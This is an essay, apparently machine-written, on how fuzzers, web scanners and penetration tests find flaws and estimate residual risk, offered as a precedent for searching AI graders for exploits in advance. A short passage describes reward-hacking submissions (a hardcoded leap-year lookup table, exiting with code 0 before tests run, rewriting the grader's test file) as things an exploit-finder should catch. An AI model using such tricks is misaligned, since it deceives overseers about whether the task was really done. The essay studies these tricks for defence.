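# Fuzzing and penetration testing as precedents for automated exploit-finding in AI

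## How security testers search for flaws, and what it means to predict an attack

Security testers attack software with its owner's permission so that they can find its flaws before someone hostile does. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the input or program that uses it. Software companies and governments have tested their systems this way for decades, using both automated tools and people. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for failures, while a scanner explores a running application or network and tries a stored list of known attack types. In a penetration test, hired people attack a system within limits on time and scope, then report what they found.

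AI developers face a similar problem, because training rewards whatever scores well on the chosen measure, including behaviour that nobody wanted. One defence is to have a model search for loopholes in the measure before anyone relies on it. If the model finds none, the developers have to decide how much to trust that result, as software security testers have long had to do.

### Fuzzers

The word "fuzz" comes from Barton Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) classifies later programs of this kind, called fuzzers, by how much they record about each run. A black-box fuzzer records only the input and output. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals to work out which input would make it follow a new path, and this analysis is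 slow. A grey-box fuzzer collects a little information that is quick to gather, usually which parts of the code ran, so it has time to run more inputs. It is also called a coverage-guided fuzzer, where coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run.

A coverage-guided fuzzer works in a loop:

1. The tester supplies a few well-formed inputs, or seeds. For an image viewer these might be ordinary image files.
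2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a chunk.
3. It runs the program on the mutated file. Extra instructions, which the tester has added to the program beforehand, record every jump from one block of code to the next.
4. If the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, the fuzzer keeps the file as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the file away.
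5. If the run broke a rule that the tester has laid down, such as "the program must not crash", the fuzzer saves the file for the report. Then it goes back to step 2.

A fuzzer can repeat these steps hundreds or thousands of times a second. Most of its power comes from step 4. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. Blind guessing succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries (256 to the fourth power). But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte triggers a new jump, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. The search then becomes four small searches of 256 possibilities each, which take about a thousand tries in total, provided the mutations fall on the right byte.

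Step 5 depends on the oracle, which is whatever decides that a test has exposed a flaw. The traditional oracle is a crash. The operating system kills the program, and the fuzzer records it. This check adds little overhead and catches many memory errors, but as Manès and colleagues point out, it misses some even when an input triggers them. Testers therefore often add a sanitizer, a modification that makes the program stop as soon as it accesses memory it should not. One popular sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, slows the program by 73% on average. Other kinds of flaws need different oracles. To detect attacks on databases, one group of researchers placed a listener between the web application and its database, because the application's replies do not reliably show whether an attack got through.

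A fuzzer can have good inputs but a poor oracle, or the reverse. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls the quality of the inputs "effectiveness" and the quality of the oracle "efficacy", and notes that most fuzzing papers measure effectiveness by code coverage. Coverage alone doesn't show whether the fuzzer would have noticed a flaw that its inputs triggered.

### Scanners

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) describe a web scanner as having three parts, a crawler, an attacker module and an analysis module. To test scanners, they built WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site with sixteen deliberate vulnerabilities.

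The crawler starts from a few addresses, follows the links, and lists every page and every place where a visitor can enter something. For each of those places, the attacker module generates values likely to trigger a flaw, covering each type of attack on its list. WackoPicko's login form, for example, puts whatever the visitor types as a username straight into a database command. A single quotation mark ends the username early, and the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection. The analysis module, which is the scanner's oracle, then examines the page that comes back. If the page contains a database error message, the quotation mark probably reached the database command.

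Crawling a site is harder than it looks. A script builds one WackoPicko form in the visitor's browser, so a crawler that only searches the page's text for links will not find it. The site also has a calendar in which every day links to the next, and a naive crawler will follow those links forever. Doupé and colleagues consider crawling arguably the most important part of a scanner, because a scanner with a poor attack engine might miss a vulnerability but will surely miss one that its crawler never reaches. A scanner is also limited by its stored list of attacks. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web security, warns against using it as a checklist, since new vulnerabilities keep appearing and no guide can list everything to test for.

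### Penetration tests

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides penetration testing into four phases. In planning, the client and the testers agree on rules and goals, and management gives its approval. In discovery, the testers map the target and check the software they find against databases of known vulnerabilities and their own knowledge. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, so the testers return to discovery from inside the system and then attack again. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases and ends with a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates their risk and recommends fixes.

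People in this loop can find obscure flaws by hand and combine several vulnerabilities to get further than any one of them would allow, as most penetration tests do. A scanner cannot easily do either. But human testers work under restrictions. The client may forbid particular tools or limit testing to certain hours, and testers may have to stop when one more step would cause damage. They also have limited time, while attackers, as Scarfone and colleagues observe, take whatever time they need and use whatever techniques they like.

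A test is representative to the extent that the tester's skills, methods, time and access match those of the adversary being imitated. Testers try to achieve this match. To imitate an outsider, they start with little more than a range of network addresses, and to imitate a malicious employee, they start with an employee's account. When a client wants both tests, testers usually do the outsider test first so that they don't bring inside knowledge to it. Imitating a particular adversary requires more, including data on how that adversary operates.

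A more representative penetration test can be less thorough. Scarfone and colleagues compare covert tests, which the client's technical staff do not know about, with overt tests, in which the staff cooperate. Covert tests give a better picture of the organisation on an ordinary day. But covert testers aim to show what damage an intruder could do, so they normally get in through the most rudimentary vulnerabilities and leave many others unfound. Overt testers can examine far more of the system, with help that few attackers will ever have.

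### The same search aimed at an AI objective

An AI objective is the reward function, grader or written specification that developers train or select an AI system to satisfy. An objective exploit is behaviour that scores well on an AI objective without doing what the objective's designers intended.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The grader runs four tests, all visible to the model: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). A legitimate submission applies the calendar rule. Another submission answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else, so it gets full marks but will be wrong about 2028.

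| In security testing | In the leap-year task |
|---|---|
| Program under test | The grader: the four tests and the code that runs them |
| Input | A submission |
| Oracle | Whatever decides that a full score was undeserved, such as hidden tests or a human reader |
| Tester | An exploit-finder: a model or program set to search for objective exploits in advance |
| Attacker | The optimizer: the system or training process that later searches for high-scoring behaviour |

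The oracle row is the most likely to confuse readers. The grader is the target here, even though it judges code as an oracle would. A person or a separate check has to recognize when a submission that passes all four tests is cheating. Otherwise, the exploit-finder can find the exploit and report no problem. In the attacker row, the optimizer need not intend any harm, because the training process only has to reinforce the lookup table when it scores well.

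### Two meanings of "predict"

People who say that testing predicts attacks may mean that testers find the flaws attackers go on to use, or that when testers find nothing, attackers will find nothing either.

The case for testing usually rests on the first meaning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends penetration testing as a way to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does harm, and compares it to a health check that catches high blood pressure in time to treat it. Scarfone and colleagues write that scanning and penetration techniques can "predict the likelihood" that an intruder could exploit potential vulnerabilities. This claim is about weaknesses the tests have found and doesn't address how many remain.

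Specialists are much more guarded about the second meaning. The computer scientist Matt Bishop holds that testing can reveal flaws but can never show that a system has none. He says testers can claim at most that the specific flaws they looked for are not there, though this gives some idea of the system's overall security. In a paper excerpted in Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley argues more generally that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

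Testers can be good at finding flaws and still fail to predict whether attackers will break in. Suppose a product has ten flaws that attackers would eventually use, and testers find nine, which the owner repairs. That is an excellent result, but if the next test finds nothing, attackers can still break in through the tenth flaw. A prediction can also be correct when the testing is poor. If an incompetent tester examines a program with no flaws, neither the tester nor attackers will find any, but the test result isn't evidence that the program is secure. Records of attacks are also a biased measure of testing, because flaws that were found and fixed in time rarely appear in them. A count of exploited flaws therefore includes the testers' failures and omits many of their successes.

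Despite Herley's asymmetry, a test that finds no flaws is still useful because it can change our estimate of how likely it is that flaws remain. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* acknowledges that "testing is not verification" and then shows how to estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the next test input exposes a new flaw. This estimate applies to inputs drawn from the same source as the tester's. It therefore has some bearing on what an attacker running the same fuzzer on a larger machine will find, but it doesn't cover an input that an attacker builds by hand after reading the source code.

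### Four ways to miss a flaw

Software engineers have a standard account of what a test must do to detect a fault. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) traces it to work by Voas and a later extension by Li and Offutt, and *FLIMs* (2025) sets out the current form. The test has to reach the faulty code, the fault has to put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state has to spread to the program's output, and the oracle has to report it. Turned around, and with one addition, this gives four ways to miss a flaw:

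1. Unreached: no test ran the code that contains the flaw.
2. Untriggered: a test ran the code, but without the value that sets the flaw off.
3. Unrecognised: a test set the flaw off, and the oracle did not flag it.
4. Out of bounds: the flaw lay outside what the tester was able or allowed to try.

"Unrecognised" covers both a wrong state that never shows in the output and a visible error that the oracle does not flag, because the run looks normal to the tester in either case. "Out of bounds" is added to cover tests that nobody could have run, which the engineers' account leaves out because it takes the test as given.

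GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives several examples. GStreamer, a multimedia framework, had spent seven years in a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, but the fuzzers covered only about 19% of its code and missed any flaw in the rest. Similarly, if the grader in the leap-year task had a special routine for submissions that run out of time, an exploit-finder that sent only quick submissions would miss any flaw in that routine.

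GitHub's example of an untriggered flaw is a fragment of a web server that divides one number by another. The divisor is 4,312 minus a "padding" value that the visitor controls, so a padding of exactly 4,312 makes the server divide by zero. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times and found no bug. If it had drawn the padding evenly from all 32-bit numbers, it would have had about one chance in two million of hitting the right one. Real fuzzers don't draw evenly, but their ordinary feedback doesn't help here, because a padding of 4,311 takes the same path through the code as a padding of 7. A fuzzer could reach 100% coverage without finding the bug. A grader can hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose it passes any submission whose process ends with status code 0, the usual signal for success. A submission that quits with code 0 before the tests begin then gets full marks. An exploit-finder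 that tried quitting early with code 1 would get no feedback showing that it was close.

Testing tools can miss flaws that are quite obvious once somebody looks. Manès and colleagues describe an overflow that overwrites a pointer (a stored memory address) with another valid address. The program runs to the end and returns a wrong result, but a fuzzer that detects only crashes reports no problem. WackoPicko has a subtler flaw that lets a customer apply the same discount coupon to an order repeatedly until the price reaches zero. This produces no crash or error message, so an oracle would need to include the shop's rules to detect it. The leap-year lookup table is another example if the exploit-finder submits it and its judge records an honest solution on the basis of four passes.

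Limits of size, time and scope put some flaws out of bounds. The fuzzer AFL caps its inputs at about one megabyte, but one flaw that GitHub cites, in the library libxml2, needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Fuzzers typically allow each run a few thousandths of a second, but a demonstration of a flaw in the PDF library Poppler took twelve hours. Testers can leave code out of scope by oversight as well as by policy. Evince, a document viewer on many Linux systems, came with a library for an old format called DjVu. The fuzzing service's build did not include that library, and GitHub's researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. The library could also be called unreached, since the border between the two labels is not sharp. A workable rule is to call code out of bounds if it was not part of what the tester set out to test. By that rule the DjVu library was out of bounds, while GStreamer's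 code was unreached because it was part of the intended test. Similarly, an exploit that rewrites the grader's test file is out of bounds for an exploit-finder that has no permission to write files, even if the later optimizer will have that permission.

More testing of the same kind helps with some of the four flaws more than others. Running the same fuzzer for longer may reach new code and may eventually produce the value 4,312, so an attacker with the tester's methods and a bigger budget is mainly a threat through unreached and untriggered flaws. Longer runs help much less with the other two. The overflow might crash the program on a later run, with a different address, but a repeated discount will never cause a crash, however many times the fuzzer runs. An attacker does not need the tester's oracle to notice that the goods are free, and is not bound by the tester's limits.

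## What statistics can say after a test that finds nothing

An attacker is easiest to predict when they run the tester's own fuzzer, because the tester has already watched it work. Even so, testers have mostly made no such predictions. Marcel Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a meeting with a security company whose black-box fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, and the individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme thinks testers can do better by computing the remaining risk from the record of the fuzzing campaign (a single run of a fuzzer, of any length).

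### Behaviours as species

Böhme took his method from ecology. Ecologists cannot collect every insect in a forest, so they have to infer from a sample how many species they missed. In one survey he cites, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years on less than half a hectare of rainforest and collected 129,494 arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) of 6,144 species.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzing campaign as a survey of the same kind. Each input corresponds to one animal. A species is anything the tester can observe the program doing with an input, such as running a particular branch of the code or making a memory error that a sanitizer catches. One input can belong to many species, since a single run passes through many branches.

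Some species are common, such as an image viewer rejecting a malformed file, which almost any random file will trigger. Most are rare, though, and Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species a fuzzer has found are informative about those it hasn't. If every species found so far has turned up thousands of times, the fuzzer probably has little left to find, but if dozens have turned up only once, there are probably others about as rare still to be found.

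### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the relevant formula during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book recounts. Let n be the number of inputs so far, and let f1 be the number of species seen exactly once, which ecologists call singletons. The estimated probability that the next input shows a new species is

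U = f1 / n

To see why, suppose that each input shows one species and that all n inputs come independently from the same fixed source. Each input is then equally likely to have come last. The last input shows a new species only if no other input shows that species, which means the species is a singleton. Since f1 of the n inputs show singletons, the last input had a chance of about f1/n of showing a new species, and the next input has nearly the same chance.

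Böhme calls U, the chance that the next input shows a new species, the discovery probability. A flaw that the fuzzer has not yet exposed would also count as a new species, provided the oracle can recognise it. The residual risk, which is the chance that the next input exposes a new flaw, therefore cannot be larger than the discovery probability, and f1/n estimates this upper bound.

A companion formula estimates how many species remain unseen. It also uses f2, the number of species seen exactly twice:

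f0 = f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs without exposing a flaw, and 50 behaviours have appeared exactly once and 25 exactly twice. Then U, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour, is 50 divided by 100 million, or 1 in 2 million, so the tester should expect to run about 2 million more inputs before seeing one. The number of behaviours still unseen is about 50² / (2 × 25) = 50.

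Böhme also gives formulas for estimating the effect of further testing. In this example, another 100 million inputs should reveal about 32 of the 50 unseen behaviours and reduce U to about 1.8 in 10 million. To get U below 1 in 100 million, the tester would need roughly 400 million more inputs, four times as many as in the original campaign.

The estimated count of unseen behaviours is much less reliable than U. If the program also had a million further behaviours, each with a 1 in 10^18 chance of appearing per input, almost certainly none would appear in 100 million inputs, so f1 and f2 would stay the same and the formula would still give 50. U would still be about right, because those million behaviours together have only a one in a trillion chance of appearing on the next input. The 50 is therefore most safely read as a minimum.

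If 100 million independent inputs expose no flaw, the chance that another input will expose one is below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. This bound is tighter than U and doesn't require the tester to count behaviours. But it is the same whether the fuzzer ran out of new code on the first day or is still finding some every minute. Counts of species distinguish these cases and let the tester estimate what more testing would find.

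U is also a probability per input, and attackers try many inputs. When Böhme wrote, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 open-source projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. At that rate, a U of 1 in 100 million would still allow up to 2,000 new behaviours on the first day. Perhaps none of them would be a flaw, but a tiny U alone does not rule out a determined attacker finding one.

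### What the bound leaves out

Böhme states that the estimate covers only flaws that the oracle can recognise. If the oracle only detects memory errors, an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights adds nothing to f1, and U can fall towards zero even if the fuzzer triggers the flaw every day.

The estimate also covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails when the phone's battery runs low. A fuzzer that can tap buttons but cannot simulate a low battery will never trigger the failure. Similarly, no fuzzer had generated the input that triggers one long-lived flaw in the video library FFmpeg.

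Finally, the estimate applies to a particular way of drawing inputs. In Böhme's words, it concerns "this Android fuzzer" or an attacker with "a similarly powerful" one. It doesn't cover an attacker who reads the source code. In GitHub's web server example, even after 100 million tries, a fuzzer that draws paddings evenly has only about a 2% chance of having hit 4,312, while an attacker who has read the code can send it on the first try.

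An exploit-finder that samples submissions from one model has the same limitation. Its estimate applies to a later optimizer only to the extent that the optimizer samples submissions in a similar way.

Böhme suggests ways to widen the guarantee, including combining estimates from fuzzers that cover different kinds of input. He also recommends borrowing from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and extreme events, which AI researchers have since used to forecast rare behaviour in language models. These ideas might extend the estimate's range, but they would not help with a flaw that the oracle cannot detect.

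### Fuzzers that change as they learn

The argument for f1/n holds only if every input comes from the same fixed source. A black-box fuzzer meets this condition, but a coverage-guided fuzzer violates it by design because it builds on its own discoveries. Its chance of finding a given flaw therefore usually rises during the campaign. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

The error can be large. For the program that checks four bytes at the start of a file, the chance that an input passes rises from one in 4.3 billion to one in 256 once the fuzzer has a file with three correct bytes. A tester who estimated the risk from the early inputs would underestimate it by a factor of about 17 million.

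Adaptive bias also distorts the counts. Most mutations of a newly kept file show the same behaviour again, so that behaviour soon stops being a singleton. This lowers f1, and therefore U, even though the fuzzer may have just reached a new part of the program.

In the original study, Böhme ran the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate despite the bias, and improved as the campaigns went on. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided campaigns. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk fell to the permitted level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

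They proposed two kinds of correction, which *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes and tests. The Reset estimator counts singletons only from the period since the fuzzer last added a seed, or since it added one of the last few. This relies on the source of inputs staying fixed between one new seed and the next. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed. It estimates the chance that a mutation of that seed will reveal something new, then averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

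Lee and Böhme also address an error unrelated to adaptation. The argument for f1/n assumed one species per input, but a single run covers many branches. If the first run covers 23 pieces of code, all 23 are singletons and the formula gives a "probability" of 23. The estimate can also exceed 1 much later. In one of their examples, f1 is 4 after 99 runs. The 100th run enters a long stretch of new code and raises f1 to 1,021, so the estimate goes from 0.04 to 10.2.

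To correct this, they count each input that contains singletons once, however many it contains. In the example, this count rises from 2 to 3, and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. The statisticians Ma and Chao developed the method for Chinese poetry, where rare characters tend to occur together in a line.

For black-box fuzzing, the improvement is large. Lee and Böhme ran 24-hour campaigns on eight programs, 20 times each, and continued the runs to measure how often new code appeared. The new estimator's typical error was about a fifth of f1/n's. With the database SQLite, the true discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate fell below that threshold at 7.2 minutes and the old one at 356 minutes. Such an overestimate can make a tester run the fuzzer longer than necessary, but it does not create false confidence.

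The results for coverage-guided fuzzing are worse. The table gives the average error over the eight programs, converted from the logarithmic scale that Lee and Böhme use.

| Estimator | What it counts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Singletons since the last new seed | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | Singletons, seed by seed | About 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, dependency-aware | Inputs with at least one singleton, seed by seed | About 33 times too high |

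The Reset estimator is the dangerous one, since a tester who relies on it could stop far too early. The others are safer because they overestimate the risk, in part by assigning a high risk to every new seed until the fuzzer has tried it. But an estimate that is 33 times too high is a rough guide at best, and for the compression library zlib the estimate was thousands of times too high.

All these figures concern the discovery of new code. Lee and Böhme also checked the estimates against actual bugs in four programs, using black-box fuzzing. They expected overestimates because most new code contains no bug, and the results confirmed this. The bound held but was very loose, with an error of 38 to 348 times the true risk for the new estimator and 124 to 3,557 times for f1/n.

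Researchers have also tried to estimate how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found these estimates tend to be too low, possibly because of adaptive bias. Liyanage had previously proposed trusting them only once f1 equals f2. In theory, coverage feedback has little left to contribute by then, and the number of unseen behaviours should be no larger than f1. The campaign with 50 singletons and 25 doubletons would fail this test, so its tester should keep fuzzing.

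In February 2026, Attanayake and colleagues published a plan to test the rule, but no results. They intend to compare coverage-guided fuzzing with purely random fuzzing, and to generate ten artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code is reachable. Until someone completes such a test, the rule is a plausible guess. Waiting for f1 to equal f2 may also take a long time, because in an earlier study, fuzzing was still reaching new code in almost all the real programs after seven days.

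### Whether tested inputs are evidence about untested ones

Some critics reject this kind of inference altogether. In a report for NASA in the early 1990s, which Böhme quotes, John Rushby compared software with a bridge. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and infer how the rest will behave, because physical systems change continuously, and a slightly heavier lorry bends the bridge slightly more. Software lacks this continuity, so the server can handle a padding of 4,311 safely and crash at 4,312. Rushby concluded that tests give information only about the runs examined, and that there is little justification for extrapolating to others.

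Böhme answers that modern estimators do not require continuity. They assume nothing about how many behaviours there are or how likely each one is. He admits that anyone can construct a small program with a branch so improbable that no estimate would reveal it, but says typical programs do not look like that.

The reply works for Böhme's question. A pollster needs only a random sample, even if neighbours don't vote alike, and a fuzzer that samples at random can likewise estimate what share of its inputs would do something new. But Rushby was concerned with what happens on a particular untested run, and knowing the share doesn't help with that. This matters for security because attackers can choose particular inputs. The claim about typical programs is empirical, and the errors that Lee and Böhme measured suggest caution about it, at least for coverage-guided fuzzers.

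Jonathan Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, is equally sceptical. He imagines running a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability, and says it is unclear what anyone should then believe about how many remain. In his view, fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about undiscovered vulnerabilities. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both, but Spring sees two obstacles to doing this with software. It is often hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the method requires the two catches to be statistically independent, which program outputs are not.

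Böhme's answer to Rushby predates Spring's paper, but the species approach meets part of Spring's criticism. A campaign that finds nothing has no crashes to tell apart, and the tester can count branches instead, which can be told apart with certainty. Independence is a more serious problem. A black-box fuzzer draws its inputs independently, and Lee and Böhme's method allows for branches that occur together. For coverage-guided fuzzers, which testers prefer, Spring's complaint is close to the problem of adaptive bias, which nobody has fully solved.

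Spring also argues on theoretical grounds that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Real computers have finite memory, but he calculates that a program with 3.5 gigabytes of it has around 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. A tester can still estimate how often a fuzzer will hit something new, but Spring's argument counts against treating a small estimate as a sign that few flaws exist. Böhme goes too far when he calls the discovery probability a statistical guarantee that no detectable vulnerability exists, since it only puts an upper limit on how often the fuzzer would find one.

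### What more machines would find

An attacker may use the same fuzzer as the tester but run it on many more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this case in *Fuzzing*, using two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability. They ran AFL on six more programs for at least 96 hours. The campaigns took more than four years of processor time in total.

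Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines. If a flaw appeared after 40 minutes on one machine, they assumed that four machines would have found it after 10. That would require the machines to share every discovery instantly and waste no effort, so a real cluster would do worse.

They found that each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries. Finding one more flaw in the same time might take twice the machines, and the next flaw twice as many again, so finding linearly more flaws takes exponentially more machines. But finding the same flaws in half the time takes only twice the machines. In the Google suite, 512 machines could find in under a minute what took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes.

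Their explanation starts from a simple model of black-box fuzzing. If the fuzzer has probability p_i of hitting species i with each input, then the expected number of species after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

For each species, the term in brackets stays close to 0 until n is around 1/p_i, then climbs to nearly 1. Suppose that about as many species have a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million as between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 4 million, and so on down. Each doubling of n then adds about the same number of species. Böhme and Falk describe this distribution as a power law, with a few very common species and a great many rare ones. They reproduced the pattern in simulations, which they present as an explanation, not a proof.

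Böhme and Falk apply the law to a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzers for a month on a hundred times as many, or 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzers for a month. They expect the attacker to find at most five more with 250 million machines, a hundred times Google's new total. With 5 million machines, twice Google's new total, they put the attacker's chance of finding even one at about 15% or less.

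The 15% figure looks too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, the law gives about 0.75 bugs for a doubling (5 × log 2 / log 100), and an attacker who expects 0.75 bugs has roughly an even chance of finding at least one. The 15% would fit if the hundredfold increase had yielded one bug. The general point still holds, because the attacker pays for 5 million machines and finds, on average, less than one bug.

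There are other reasons to be cautious about these bounds. The vulnerability counts come from 25 different programs, so they may not apply to an attacker who concentrates on one product. Most of the comparisons cover increases of between eightfold and a few hundredfold, far short of 250 million machines. Individual programs also did not always follow the curve. With the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than 8, while coverage of the library libxml2 jumped unexpectedly. When Böhme and Falk extended the libxml2 campaigns to three months, they found two phases, each with its own steady rate.

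The practitioners Böhme and Falk consulted raised a bigger problem. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of the input format can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that testers should build better fuzzers when the old ones stop finding bugs. But attackers can do the same, and because Böhme and Falk's law assumes the fuzzer stays the same, it doesn't apply to an attacker with a better one.

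### Many flaws, all equally rare

The exponential law also fails if all flaws are equally hard to find, as Böhme and Falk note. The security engineer Ross Anderson explored such a case in 2001, with a defender and a single attacker both sampling from a large pool of rare bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has 100,000 flaws and each takes an average of 100 million hours of testing to find. The attacker has time for 1,000 hours of testing and the defender has time for a million.

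The attacker should expect to find one flaw (100,000 × 1,000 / 100 million). The defender should expect to find about 1,000 in a million hours of testing, and fixes them all. But those are 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is not among them. The defender's work lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one usable flaw from 63.2% to 62.8%.

Suppose the hours are the same, but the flaws are distributed as in Böhme and Falk, so that each doubling of the total testing time finds one more. The attacker's 1,000 hours add a tenth of one percent to the defender's million, so the attacker should expect to find about 0.0014 new flaws, which is about a one in 700 chance of finding any. The defender's thousandfold advantage in testing time is the same in both cases, but it hardly helps when the flaws are numerous and equally rare, and it helps a great deal when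 early testing has removed the flaws that are easiest to find.

A defender can get some idea of which case applies by counting how often each flaw turns up. In the case of equally rare flaws, about 990 would turn up once and about 5 twice. The formula for unseen species then gives 990² / (2 × 5), or about 98,000 flaws still to find, which is close to the true figure of 99,000. In practice, developers often fix a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, so nobody can count how often it would have turned up again. A test that finds no flaws provides no counts of flaws at all, so the tester has to count branches of code instead, and the flaws may be distributed quite differently from the branches.

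## Controlled experiments with automated tools of different strength

An estimate based on one fuzzer's record applies only to attackers who search the way that fuzzer does. To learn what a different tool or a person would find, researchers have to test several tools and human testers on the same target, ideally one whose flaws they already know.

### Eleven scanners on one site

Doupé and colleagues built WackoPicko, the photo-sharing site with sixteen deliberate flaws, so that they could count what each scanner missed. They tried eleven scanners, eight commercial and three open-source, at prices from nothing to tens of thousands of dollars. Each scanner ran three times, with more human help each time:

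1. The scanner received only the address of the home page.
2. It also received a working username and password, or a recorded login.
3. Before the scan, a person used the site while the scanner recorded the traffic. The person visited the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture, bought one and applied a coupon.

Even with full help, no scanner found more than six of the sixteen flaws, and all eleven together found eight. The published results list 50 detections, of which 33 needed no help, 5 needed the login and 12 needed the demonstration. But the help added only one flaw to the combined total of eight, a script injection behind a form written in Flash.

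Doupé and colleagues also asked a group of students with average security skills to examine the site. The students found fifteen of the sixteen flaws, missing only the one that let anyone with the right address open a high-quality picture without buying it. The comparison is loose because the paper gives few details about how the students worked, but the gap between fifteen and eight is large.

Doupé and colleagues found no strong correlation between a scanner's price and its capability. Longer scans did not necessarily find more flaws either. Burp, the fastest scanner, cost about $190 and finished in 74 seconds, while N-Stalker took six hours, and each found six flaws.

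The table below sorts the eight flaws that every scanner missed by how far the most successful scanner got.

| Flaw | How far the scanners got | Way of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator's username and password are both "admin" | One scanner logged in and did not report it | Unrecognised |
| A picture comment can carry a malicious script, once the visitor confirms a preview | One scanner posted a working script and did not report it | Unrecognised |
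| Changing the user number in an address opens other people's profiles | One scanner used a number that worked and did not report it | Unrecognised |
| A coupon works repeatedly until the order is free | All eleven reached the coupon page after the demonstration | Unrecognised |
| Anyone with the address can open an unbought picture | Ten scanners requested the vulnerable page after the demonstration | Unrecognised |
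| A new user's first name can carry a database command | Five scanners created accounts, but perhaps none tried this attack | Untriggered |
| A picture's tag can make an upload overwrite other files on the server | Nine scanners never managed to upload a picture | Unreached |
| Administrators' session numbers are easy to guess | No scanner received an administrator's login | Out of bounds |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. For example, the results don't show whether any scanner applied the same coupon twice, but the scanners had no information about the shop's rules, so none could have detected the flaw.

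Five of the eight misses are therefore mainly failures of the oracle, which is why the demonstration helped so little. It led the scanners to pages they could not have found alone but gave them no way to recognize a flaw there. The flaws are also connected, so a scanner that had detected its successful login as "admin" could have gone on to examine the administrators' session numbers.

WackoPicko makes the text of a picture comment harmless on the preview page but not on the final page. Doupé and colleagues think most scanners detected the harmless text in the preview, marked the field as safe and stopped testing it. This shortcut saves time on most sites, but it can hide a flaw like this one.

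A better oracle let Burp find one flaw that the other ten scanners missed. WackoPicko has a password checker that passes whatever the visitor types to the server's command line, but the page never shows the command's output. Burp submitted a command that takes a long time to run and detected the flaw from the delay in the page's response. The other scanners reached the same form, some of them hundreds of times, but didn't report the flaw.

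WackoPicko is only one site, and its builders chose the flaws. With different flaws, the scanners might have found six or twelve of the sixteen, so the proportion they found matters less than why they missed the others.

### Scanner tests and real flaws

In *State of The Art*, published the same year, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues compared the attacks that leading scanners try with the vulnerabilities reported in real web applications. The two seemed to match well, since the same four categories led both lists: cross-site scripting (planting a script that runs in another visitor's browser), SQL injection, information leaks, and other injection attacks that they called cross-channel scripting.

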